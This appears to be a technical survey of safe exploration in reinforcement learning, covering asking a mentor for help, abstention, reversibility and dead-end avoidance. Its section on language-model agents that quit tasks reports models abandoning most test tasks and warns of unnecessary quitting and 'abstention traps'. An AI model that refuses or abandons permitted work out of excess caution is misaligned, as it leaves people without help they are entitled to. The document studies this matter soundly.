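Kosoy's guarantee for agents with a mentor assumes a finite number of states, as does the one for agents that request roll-outs, and both bounds on regret grow in proportion to that number. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent with a finite number of states can, given enough time, ask about every one of them. Outside small examples, there are too many states for this to be possible. A black-and-white camera with only 100 pixels can produce $2^{100}$ different images (about $10^{30}$), so a robot that relies on one may never see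 the same image twice. The robot therefore has to apply what the mentor did in one state to other states.

The assumption that makes this possible is *local generalization*. Describe each state $s$ by $n$ numbers, so that any two states have a distance between them. Let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids a catastrophe there. Local generalization holds if there is a constant $L$ such that, for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

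$$\big|\,\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\,\big| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

If $s$ and $s'$ are close, the advice the mentor gave in $s'$ is nearly as safe in $s$ as the mentor's advice for $s$. For example, suppose a robot describes ramps by their slope and $L$ is 0.01 per degree. If the mentor drove slowly down a 10-degree ramp, then driving slowly down a 12-degree ramp is at most 2 percentage points riskier than what the mentor would do there.

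The numbers that describe a state have to reflect its dangers. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped for every spot above 3 mm, size in millimetres would be a bad description, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The agent only needs to be able to measure how far its current state is from the nearest relevant state in its memory. It doesn't have to know $L$ or the description itself.

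### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first studied an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. If $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability of avoiding one at step $t$, given that none has happened before, the agent's chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t).$$

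As on the delivery robot's route through the crowd, small risks add up over a long run.

Learning theory usually requires the average loss per step to go to zero, which is far too weak here. Suppose an agent's risk per step is $1/\sqrt{T}$ in a run of $T$ steps. This risk shrinks as runs get longer, but in a run of 10,000 steps it is still 1% per step, and the agent's chance of surviving the run is about $10^{-44}$. The 2024 paper therefore requires the *total* added risk, measured as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, to go to zero. It calls this property *subconstant* regret.

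The total can't shrink during a run, since each step can only add risk to it (at least if the mentor's actions are the safest ones). But the total is smaller for runs that are planned to be longer, because an agent that will act for a billion steps has to follow stricter rules from its first step than one that will act for a thousand.

The agent never observes the probabilities $\mu_t$. This is realistic, because a robot that has crossed a road safely a hundred times can barely tell a risk of zero from a risk of one in a thousand. The agent can learn about danger only from the mentor.

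Matching the mentor's chance of survival is worth little if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues think any high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

### When asking for help is not enough

A mentor and local generalization are still not enough to guarantee safety. The 2024 paper proves that if the mentor's policy can be anything, every agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments where the mentor always survives.

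The proof divides a line of states into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and what the agent learns in one section gives it no information about the next. Local generalization limits how risky the wrong action can be, because advice given at the edge of a section must still be nearly safe in the middle.

Suppose there are a million steps, a line of length 1 is divided into 10,000 sections, and $L=1$. The wrong action then has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it chooses wrongly about half the time, on about 450,000 steps. Its chance of survival is about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000.

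More sections would make each mistake less harmful, while fewer would let the agent ask about every section. The construction works because the number of sections can grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.

To rule out such cases, Plaut and co-authors assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too flexible. They measure flexibility by the *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of states on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. For example, the class of rules "drive if the slope is below some limit, otherwise stop" has VC dimension 1. For any single slope, one rule leads to driving and another to stopping, but no rule leads to stopping on the gentler of two slopes and driving on the steeper one. In the proof above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which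 grows without limit.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the environment doesn't concentrate the next state too narrowly. Formally, the next state may be at most $1/\sigma$ times as likely to fall in any set of states as it would be under some fixed baseline distribution. If the environment can choose the exact next state, the class needs a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition. Even the simple class of slope limits fails it.

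### Following the default, and when to ask

The agent in the later paper by Plaut and colleagues combines an ordinary learning algorithm, which they call the default, with a test for unfamiliar states. In its concrete form with two actions, the default keeps a weight for each of a large number of candidate policies. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The default proposes an action by drawing at random in proportion to the weights. If policies with 80% of the weight say "drive", it proposes driving with probability 80%.
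2. The agent searches its memory for the nearest state in which it asked for help and the mentor took this same action.
3. If that state is within a distance $\varepsilon$, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the state and the action in its memory.
5. Whatever the outcome of the test, it also checks the default against the mentor with a small probability $k/T$. Every candidate policy that disagrees with the mentor then has its weight divided by about 2.7, relative to those that agree.

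The search in step 2 covers only states where the mentor took the proposed action. Suppose the robot is on a 12-degree ramp and the default proposes driving. The robot drives only if it remembers the mentor driving on a similar slope, and otherwise asks for help. A memory of the mentor stopping at 12.1 degrees doesn't count, because stopping is a different action.

The robot needs the random checks in step 5 because the default can be wrong in familiar situations too. If the mentor drives at 11.9 degrees and stops at 12, a robot at 12 degrees may pass the test and drive anyway. Local generalization limits the added risk of that mistake to $L\varepsilon$, and the checks limit how often the robot makes it.

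### Three steps to a guarantee

The proof consists of three *reductions*. A reduction shows how to use any algorithm that solves one problem to solve another, so a better algorithm for the first problem in the chain would also improve the final result.

We can adapt a learner that finds out the mentor's action after every step to work with only occasional feedback. The new learner finds out the mentor's action with probability $k/T$ per step and learns from those steps alone. If the original learner makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes in $k$ steps, the new one makes at most $\frac{T}{k}R(k)$ in $T$ steps on average. For example, a learner that gets feedback on one step in 30 and makes 10 mistakes on those steps will make about 300 overall.

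The original learner must therefore make very few mistakes. This is possible because its class includes the mentor's policy, which never errs. Suppose a learner follows the majority of a million candidate policies and deletes every one that turns out to be wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining policies, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. For a class with VC dimension $d$, the number of mistakes grows like $d\log T$. Learning algorithms without a perfect candidate typically have bounds of about $\sqrt{T}$, which would be too large for the rest of the proof.

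The test for unfamiliar states limits the risk added by each mistake to $L\varepsilon$, so the total added risk is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes. However, the agent must ask roughly $1/\varepsilon^n$ extra questions in unfamiliar states, because that is how many states at least $\varepsilon$ apart fit into an $n$-dimensional space.

The 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophes left open whether an agent in a multichain MDP without resets can earn nearly as much reward as possible while asking the mentor for help less and less often. The later paper shows that it can, if the standard is the mentor's reward, and that it doesn't need a new algorithm. If an agent's total added risk is at most $R$ for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, its regret in a multichain MDP is at most $(T+1)R$.

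### Worse states and worse actions

This last reduction is surprising because avoiding catastrophe doesn't normally earn reward. A robot that never leaves its charging pad, for example, is safe but does nothing useful. Another problem is that the 2024 paper compares the agent with the mentor only on the states the agent visits, so an agent in "hell" still appears to do well.

Plaut and colleagues solve both problems by splitting regret into two parts. Let $s_t^m$ be the state that the mentor would be in at step $t$ after acting alone from the start, and $s_t$ the agent's state. The agent's regret is then the sum of

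$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t^m,\pi^m(s_t^m)) - \sum_t r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\Big]}_{\text{from being in worse states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)) - \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]}_{\text{from taking worse actions}}.$$

Suppose the mentor would have stayed in a room and earned a reward of 1 per step. The agent instead went through a one-way door into another room, where the mentor would earn 0.9 and the agent earns 0.8. The agent loses 0.1 per step from being in the worse room and another 0.1 from acting worse than the mentor would there. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that ends up in hell loses everything from being in the worse place, since no other action there would earn more.

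The second part is small because the agent rarely departs from the mentor's actions. To bound the first part, we can pick any set of states for each step and define a catastrophe as the agent's next state falling outside that set. The agent never observes the risks, so it behaves the same way whichever sets we pick, and the guarantee holds for all of them at once. Its chance of landing in any set of states, good or bad, must therefore stay close to what the mentor's actions would have given it.

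Adding up these small differences shows that at every step, the agent's probability of being in any given set of states is within $R$ of the mentor's. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in different states lowers the agent's expected reward by at most $R$ per step, and $TR$ in total. The robot on its charging pad doesn't satisfy the condition, because the pad itself is dangerous under some definitions of catastrophe.

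### How much help a million steps would take

The agent's regret and its number of questions are both of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

multiplied by factors for $L$, the flexibility of the policy class and the spread of the states, and in the case of regret by a logarithm. This is sublinear for every $n$, so the average loss and the rate of asking both go to zero. To achieve it, the designers set $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and check the default on about $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ steps.

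The table shows this calculation for a million steps. It ignores constants and logarithms, and assumes that $L=1$ and that the distance between any two states is at most about 1.

| Numbers describing a state | Threshold $\varepsilon$ | Questions in unfamiliar states | Random checks | Mistakes | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 32 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 10% |
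| 10 | 0.28 | 285,000 | 534,000 | 1.9 | 53% |

With one number per state, the agent asks on about 3% of steps. With ten, the random checks alone take up more than half of all steps, and the bound still allows the agent to lose more than half the reward. To reduce the checks to 3% of steps with ten numbers, the agent would have to run for $10^{33}$ steps.

High-dimensional spaces are so large that keeping the threshold at 0.001 in ten dimensions could take $10^{30}$ questions. The agent therefore has to accept a much coarser threshold, which makes each mistake worse, and it needs a great many checks to keep the number of mistakes near two.

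Even the first row is optimistic, because for a policy class with VC dimension 1, the logarithm multiplies the added risk by about 14, raising it from 3% to 44%. These are upper bounds, and an agent may do far better in an environment with more structure. The paper suggests that examples from the mentor before the start could improve the bounds considerably, because the agent would no longer have to ask questions across the whole space.

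### What the agent has to know already

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because of the computation it requires. The default may have to keep track of up to $(41T)^d$ candidate policies. For a million steps, that is about 41 million policies if the VC dimension is 1, and about $10^{38}$ if it is 5. The designers also need to know a class that contains the mentor's policy, and the agent has to observe the full state.

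The most serious limitation is that the agent must measure distances perfectly. This amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which the paper describes as a major open problem. If the robot's camera can't distinguish a dry ramp from an icy one, the icy ramp looks familiar and the robot drives down it without asking. Kosoy's agent fails in a similar way when the truth isn't among its hypotheses. In both cases, the agent gets no warning that its safeguard has stopped working.

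I still think similarity is the better starting point for a practical system. Designers can test a detector on situations they kept out of the training data, but it is hard to test whether a list of hypotheses contains the truth. Ebtekar and Cohen's pessimistic agent needs neither a short list of hypotheses nor a measure of distance between situations, and it has sublinear regret relative to its best mentor, but no computer can run it exactly.

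### Learning when nobody is there to ask

As the number of AI systems grows, giving each one a human supervisor may become impractical. Even when help is coming, a system may have to behave safely until it arrives. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) therefore replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing.

At each step their agent sees an input $x$, again described by $n$ numbers, and has two choices. It can *abstain*, which always gives a reward of 0, or *commit*, which means following a policy it learned earlier. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. The origin, $x=0$, stands for the situation best covered by what the agent learned earlier, and committing there is worthwhile. Inputs further from the origin are less familiar. The reward for committing can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so it can't drop suddenly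 near the origin.

If the agent abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned. The only way to learn is to commit, so it must decide where it can afford to. The algorithm does this as follows:

1. It draws a *trusted region* around the origin with a radius of $\ln T$, and divides the region into small cubes.
2. If an input lies outside the region, it abstains.
3. If an input lies inside, it commits, unless it already has strong evidence that committing in that cube is harmful on average.
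4. After each commitment, it updates its estimate for that cube.

In a run of a million steps where each input is a single number, the radius is 13.8 and the algorithm uses about 2,800 intervals of width 0.01. With $L=1$, the worst possible reward inside the region is about −14. A step with that reward is bad, but a million-step run can tolerate a limited number of them in every interval.

This is the same optimism that leads UCRL2 into traps, but it is acceptable within the region because the radius limits the harm a mistake can do. The method combines optimism and pessimism much as Kosoy's safety envelope does. It doesn't need the envelope's list of safe actions for each hypothesis, but the agent must know $L$ and how noisy the rewards are.

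For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most of order

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} \;+\; T\,\Pr\big[\|x\|\ge \ln T\big],$$

where $\sigma$ now measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region. The second counts the inputs outside it, where the agent abstains and may miss a reward of up to 1 each time. Both are sublinear, because as the planned run gets longer, the region grows to include almost all inputs.

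The guarantee is of little use for short runs. Ignoring constants, the first term is about 1.9 million for $n=1$ and a million steps, whereas an agent that always abstains has a regret of at most a million. After $10^{12}$ steps, the term is about 8% of $T$.

In small simulations of up to 500,000 steps, the algorithm did much better than this suggests. Liaw and Plaut compared it with agents that always commit or always abstain, and with a standard optimistic algorithm. In the hardest case, the reward for committing was $1-|x|$, which is positive only near the origin. The inputs came from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values. The optimistic algorithm did terribly, while the cautious one learned where to commit. When the inputs came from a normal distribution instead, extreme values were so rare that the optimistic algorithm also did well. Caution therefore matters most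 when an agent regularly meets situations far outside its experience.

### When even caution cannot help

Liaw and Plaut also prove two impossibility results. The first concerns agents that commit on their first step whatever the input, as many standard algorithms do to try every option once. If inputs are so spread out that their average distance from the origin is infinite, as with the Cauchy distribution, some reward function gives that single step infinite expected regret. Abstaining for a fixed number of steps before committing blindly doesn't help.

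The other result shows that a cautious agent also fails if every input is far from familiar ones. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, every input is at distance 1,000 from the origin, and $L=1$. Committing may earn 1 every time, or −999 every time. An agent that never commits loses 1,000 in the first case, while one that commits even once loses at least 999 in the second. The agent can't tell which case it is in without committing, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. This is the Heaven or Hell problem again, and the familiar policy at the origin doesn't help because it is too far away.

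In this result, the distance grows with the length of the run. The trusted region would reach inputs at a fixed distance of 100 only in a run of at least $e^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{43}$, so in practice the agent would always abstain on them.

The example also shows how this model differs from one with traps. A loss of 999 ruins a run of 1,000 steps but hardly matters in a run of a billion. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every run length, and suggest extending it to MDPs with inescapable states. Their agent can also abstain safely at any time, which isn't true of a car on a motorway or a surgeon halfway through an operation.

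### Letting language models quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru, Plaut and colleagues, 2025) tested a practical form of abstention on AI agents built from language models. In one example, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery. An agent that goes ahead may give access to the wrong person, while one that can stop can ask which Alice Smith the user means.

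The researchers ran 12 models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment in which another language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The instructions were harmless but left out important details, and the simulator was designed to create risky situations. A language model then scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Each model attempted the tasks under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, the second said the agent could quit at any time, and the third said it must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A researcher who knew nothing about ToolEmu wrote the third version, so that it wouldn't be tailored to the test.

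Giving the agents the option to quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average. Telling them when they must quit raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. For four of the models, the table compares results under the strict instructions with results when quitting was not mentioned.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
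| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The averages understate how much helpfulness fell in the models that quit. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Most of the open models rarely quit, and their helpfulness rose slightly.

Agents also lose little helpfulness by quitting when the tasks are this treacherous. Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned nearly three quarters of them and its helpfulness score barely fell, but that score was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. The experiment didn't include ordinary, safe tasks, so it can't show how often the same instructions would make an agent quit unnecessarily. As a precaution for high-stakes work, though, a paragraph of instructions takes almost no effort to add, and it made several models much safer.

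Training a model to abstain is harder than instructing it to. A natural approach is to reward correct answers, penalise wrong ones and give abstentions a score of zero. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows how this can destroy the model's learning signal. Many training methods generate several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If the model abstains every time, no answer beats the average and the model learns nothing, even if it could have found the right answer. Other researchers have found the same problem and call it an "abstention trap".

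Liaw and Plaut's agent has the same difficulty outside its trusted region, where it never commits and so never learns that committing would have been better. For language models, the 2026 paper proposes a remedy similar to an existing method that has the model always answer and state its confidence, and rewards it for being correct and well calibrated. Designers can then decide separately how much confidence an action requires, and require more for actions that nobody can undo.

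## Can an agent explore only where recovery stays possible?

An agent that can neither ask for help nor safely do nothing can still protect itself by visiting only states it can return from. It doesn't need a list of dangers, because it treats every state without a way back as dangerous. But it has to know about the way back before it sets out.

### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel point out that people routinely explore this way. Skiers avoid a slope that leads into a valley with no lift. A novice flying a model helicopter keeps it low enough to land safely if the rotor stops.

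Their algorithm turns this habit into a constraint. Suppose somebody recalls the agent at a random time $T$, when it is in state $s_T$. Its exploration policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy $\pi_r$ would then bring it back to its home state $s_0$ with probability at least $\delta$, averaged over the environments it considers possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\pi_r \text{ leads from } s_T \text{ to } s_0)\big] \ge \delta.$$

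Among the δ-safe policies, the agent follows the one with the best combination of reward and expected discovery.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show why simpler definitions of safety fail:

- It isn't enough that a way back exists. A robot may be certain that one of two corridors leads out of the basement and the other ends in a shaft. If it doesn't know which is which, it shouldn't go down there.
- It isn't enough to label states and actions as safe or unsafe. If a corridor carries a 1% risk on each crossing, a policy that crosses it once is 0.99-safe, but a policy of pacing up and down it for ever is not.
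- It isn't enough to plan with average probabilities. Suppose a door is equally likely to be always open or always locked. On average it opens half the time, so a planner that uses the average concludes that a robot will get through if it keeps trying. If the door is locked, the robot can try for ever.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans with average probabilities but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure how a move will turn out. The penalty makes the algorithm overcautious. In one grid world, an unseen square has five possible heights, one of which would block the return path, so the true risk is 20%, but the algorithm counts it as 40%.

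The calculation then splits into two steps. The algorithm first finds the return policy with the best guaranteed chance of getting home from each state, which is an ordinary planning problem. It then finds the best exploration policy that keeps the average chance of getting home at or above $\delta$. It repeats both steps after every move because each move reveals more of the map.

The main test simulated a rover on a real map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could drive into a crater and never get out. The table shows how much each version reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of the height map over 15,000 steps.

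| Safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of these versions learned more than twice as much. Caution can help exploration by keeping an agent from getting stuck. A version that used average probabilities without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained rover, even at a level of 0.98.

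The safety level applies separately at every step, because the algorithm treats the agent's current position as home whenever it replans. If each of 100 successive plans carried the full 2% risk allowed, the chance of still having a way back would be about 13%. The rover also started with a satellite map and could measure nearby heights before driving there. Without such information, it could not have known which slopes to avoid.

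### Growing a safe region

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) distinguish whether a state is safe from whether the agent can get there and back. In their algorithm, SafeMDP, every state has a safety score that must stay above a limit $h$. The agent doesn't know the scores in advance, but it can get a noisy measurement of a state's score by visiting it.

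SafeMDP starts from a small set of states $S$ that are known to be safe and connected to one another. It may add a state only if it meets three conditions at once:

$$R(S) = R^{\text{safe}}(S) \cap R^{\text{reach}}(S) \cap R^{\text{return}}(S).$$

The state must have a score above the limit, the agent must be able to reach it in one step from the current set, and there must be a path back to the set that passes only through safe states. A ledge that is safe to stand on but impossible to climb back from fails the last condition.

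The agent has to judge a state's safety before visiting it, so SafeMDP assumes that the safety score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Suppose the minimum safe score is 0.5 and $L$ is 0.1 per metre. If the agent is confident that its current state scores at least 0.8, it can infer that everything within 3 metres is safe. SafeMDP also models the scores with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby points tend to have similar values. Each measurement therefore narrows the range of plausible scores nearby.

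The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. It adds every state that meets the three conditions, using the lowest plausible scores.
2. It picks out the states in the set where a good measurement could prove that some further state is safe.
3. It sends the agent to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path, and measures the score there.
4. It stops when no remaining measurement could tell it much.

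As with Kosoy's safety envelope, the agent is pessimistic about which states are safe to enter and optimistic about where it might learn something. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designers choose, the agent never enters an unsafe state and still finds the whole region it could safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy.

They tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre part of the same Martian landscape, with a hill and a crater. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm limited it to 25 degrees to leave a margin. Comparing SafeMDP with simpler explorers shows what each condition contributes.

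| Explorer | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Without the return condition | Soon reached a state with no safe path onwards |
| Without the safety limit | Crossed the crater's edge and tried an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Tried an unsafe move after some exploration |
| Without step 2 | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |

Turchetta and colleagues ran the rover experiment with a less cautious setting than the theorem requires, because a guarantee for the whole run made the rover too conservative. They also had to tune the terrain model to get both safety and good exploration.

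The smoothness assumption resembles Plaut's local generalization, but SafeMDP also requires the agent to measure safety as it explores, as a rover can measure the slope under its wheels. Plaut's agent never observes how close it came to a catastrophe. SafeMDP also assumes that the agent knows exactly where each move leads, though not how dangerous it is. Its guarantee does not cover a cliff edge sharper than $L$ allows, or a danger that the score leaves out.

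Later methods relaxed the second assumption. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) describes one, ActSafe, that learns a model of where actions lead while it explores. ActSafe combines optimism about what to explore with pessimism about safety, and works in much larger environments than SafeMDP's grids.

### A second policy that learns to go back

When engineers have no map or safety score, an agent can try to learn from experience which actions it can reverse. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) jointly train a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return to the starting state. The two policies take turns, so the agent can attempt the task repeatedly without a person having to reset everything each time.

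The reset policy can also block actions. Before taking an action, the agent checks the reset policy's value estimate $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, this value is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. When the value is below a threshold $Q_{\min}$, the agent drops the action and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, it can return from more places, so the agent can explore a larger area.

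This reduced the number of manual resets in several simulated tasks. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut resets by 78% without slowing learning. An agent learning to push a puck needed half as many resets as with standard training. A robot running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many, and its final performance was better because it wasted less time at the bottom.

This approach is weakest for actions the agent has never tried, because the estimated chance of getting back is then little more than a guess. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained up to 50 separate value estimates, which tend to disagree about unfamiliar situations. A cautious agent can refuse an action if even one estimate is too low. In the grid world, however, the only agent that explored efficiently was the one that went ahead if at least one estimate was high enough. Agents that used the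 average or the lowest estimate failed to solve the task at higher thresholds.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The method can therefore reduce the number of times a robot falls from a cliff, but it offers little protection against the first fall. Fewer falls mean less work for a laboratory technician who resets the robot, but if nobody can rescue it, what it learns from the first fall comes too late.

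PAINT, a later method from *When to Ask for Help* (2022), has the same limitation. It trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states and checks whether the agent is currently in one. This is a sensible way to decide when to call a technician, but the agent asks for help only after it already needs to be rescued.

### Which came first?

Another clue to reversibility is the order in which things happen. Grinsztajn and colleagues used this clue in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021). As Sorstkins and colleagues describe it, the method records many runs and estimates, for any two states $s$ and $s'$, how often $s$ comes after $s'$:

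$$\psi(s,s') = \frac{\text{expected number of times } s \text{ follows } s'}{\text{expected number of times both occur, in either order}}.$$

$\psi$ measures how often one state comes after another, counting only pairs that occur within a fixed number of steps of each other. A robot that drives back and forth between an office and a corridor is in the corridor after the office about as often as before it, so $\psi$ is near 0.5. But the bottom of a stairwell always comes after the top, so $\psi$ for that pair is 1. The agent rejects an action if the resulting states almost always come after the current one.

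The method needs no reward or human labels, since the recordings already contain the order of events. However, it can wrongly classify a move as irreversible because the recordings never show it being reversed. If a robot always drives from the office to the post room and the recording ends there, the post room always comes second, even though the robot could have driven back. The agent also can't learn anything about the bottom of the stairs unless the recordings include a fall down them.

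Researchers have also used reachability to discourage lasting damage to the agent's surroundings. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Krakovna and colleagues, measures how easily an agent in state $\tilde{s}$ could get to state $s$:

$$R_{\gamma}(\tilde{s};s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(\tilde{s};s)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi$ is the number of steps the journey takes under policy $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state 10 steps away scores about 0.90, one 100 steps away scores 0.37, and one the agent can never reach scores 0. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the score becomes the probability of ever getting there, so only permanent losses count. The agent pays a penalty when its actions make states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

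In a large environment, the agent may never return to exactly the same state, so the paper also defines a version that gives partial credit for reaching a similar one. A robot that puts a chair back a centimetre out of place receives almost no penalty, while one that breaks a vase receives the full penalty, provided the similarity measure takes vases into account.

### Irreversible is not the same as harmful

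An irreversible action can be harmless, like going through a one-way door into an equally good room. An agent that refuses all such actions cannot do ordinary tasks like frying an egg or posting a letter. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the agent can get back from at least one of the states with the highest reward, which excludes tasks that cannot be undone once completed. Penalizing irreversible actions is more flexible, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, but the designers then have to decide how heavily to penalize an irreversible loss.

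An agent can also return to its starting point after doing permanent harm. In Eysenbach and colleagues' running task, the reset policy earned reward mainly for standing upright near the starting point. A household robot with a similar reward could break a glass, return to its corner and count as fully reset. Whether a reset undoes the damage depends on what the designers include in the state description.

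### What an undo button shows

*Learning to Undo* reports the most striking result of these methods, cutting catastrophic failures by over 99%. Its agent keeps a running estimate of how likely it is to return to its current state within a set number of steps after each action, and lowers the reward for actions that make a return unlikely. If an action's outcome looks about three times as bad as the agent expected, the algorithm undoes the action by putting the agent back in its previous state.

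Sorstkins and colleagues tested this in two small, standard environments, over 100,000 episodes each. In Cliff Walking, an agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid along the edge of a cliff. In the taxi problem, it can try to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place. The ablation study, which turns off parts of the method, is more informative than the main result.

| Version | Falls per episode, Cliff Walking | Illegal actions per episode, taxi |
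|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 2.209 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.378 | 111.8 |
| Undo only | 0.004 | 0.03 |
| Full method | 0.004 | 0.07 |

All of the improvement comes from the undo operation, and the reversibility penalty on its own makes the agent slightly worse. In the taxi problem, the full method undid 111.5 actions per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions under standard learning. This suggests that the agent kept attempting illegal actions at about the same rate, while the simulator erased them before they counted.

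The agent takes an action, observes the reward and the next state, and only then decides whether to undo it. It couldn't undo an action that led into a real trap, and the benchmarks contain no traps. An agent that steps off the cliff loses 100 points and reappears at the start, and an illegal action in the taxi problem loses the agent 10 points and leaves the taxi where it was.

Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a safe way to restore the previous state, which can be hard to provide in a real system. Their results give good reason to build an undo operation where one is possible, as it sometimes is in software, but no evidence that an agent can learn to avoid irreversible mistakes.

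### Dead-ends, where failure has not happened yet

An agent in a dead-end is already certain to fail, like a robot that has rolled off the top step but hasn't yet landed. Learning to avoid only the final moment doesn't help, because by then no action can prevent the failure.

Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed *intrinsic fear* in 2016 as an early attempt to deal with this. They had noticed that an agent whose value estimates come from a neural network may keep repeating old catastrophes. Once it learns to avoid them, it stops seeing examples, and the network gradually forgets. They added a second network that estimates how likely a catastrophe is within a fixed number of steps, and penalized the agent for entering states where the estimate is high. The penalty does not cover mistakes that lead to catastrophe only after that many steps.

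In 2019 Mehdi Fatemi and other colleagues removed the window by working directly with dead-ends, no matter how far off the failure was. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to agents that learn only from existing records.

The method gives a reward of −1 when a run ends in failure and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The total reward of a run is then −1 or 0, so its expected value is minus the probability of failure. If $Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the best expected total after action $a$ in state $s$, then $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of failure that the agent can still achieve. It has three parts:

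$$-Q_D^*(s,a) = P_D + F_D + M_D.$$

Here $P_D$ is the probability that the action leads to a dead-end, $F_D$ the probability that it causes immediate failure, and $M_D$ the probability that the agent avoids both but fails later despite making the best possible decisions. Suppose an action leads to a dead-end 80% of the time, and otherwise to a state where the best policy still fails 25% of the time. Then $-Q_D^*$ is $0.8 + 0 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.85$. $Q_D^*$ is −1 for every action if and only if the agent is already in a dead-end.

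The theory then caps how often an agent may choose each action:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a).$$

In the example, the agent may take the action at most 15% of the time. It can never take an action certain to lead to a dead-end. The rule needs no separate threshold for what counts as too dangerous, and it leaves the agent free to explore low-risk actions.

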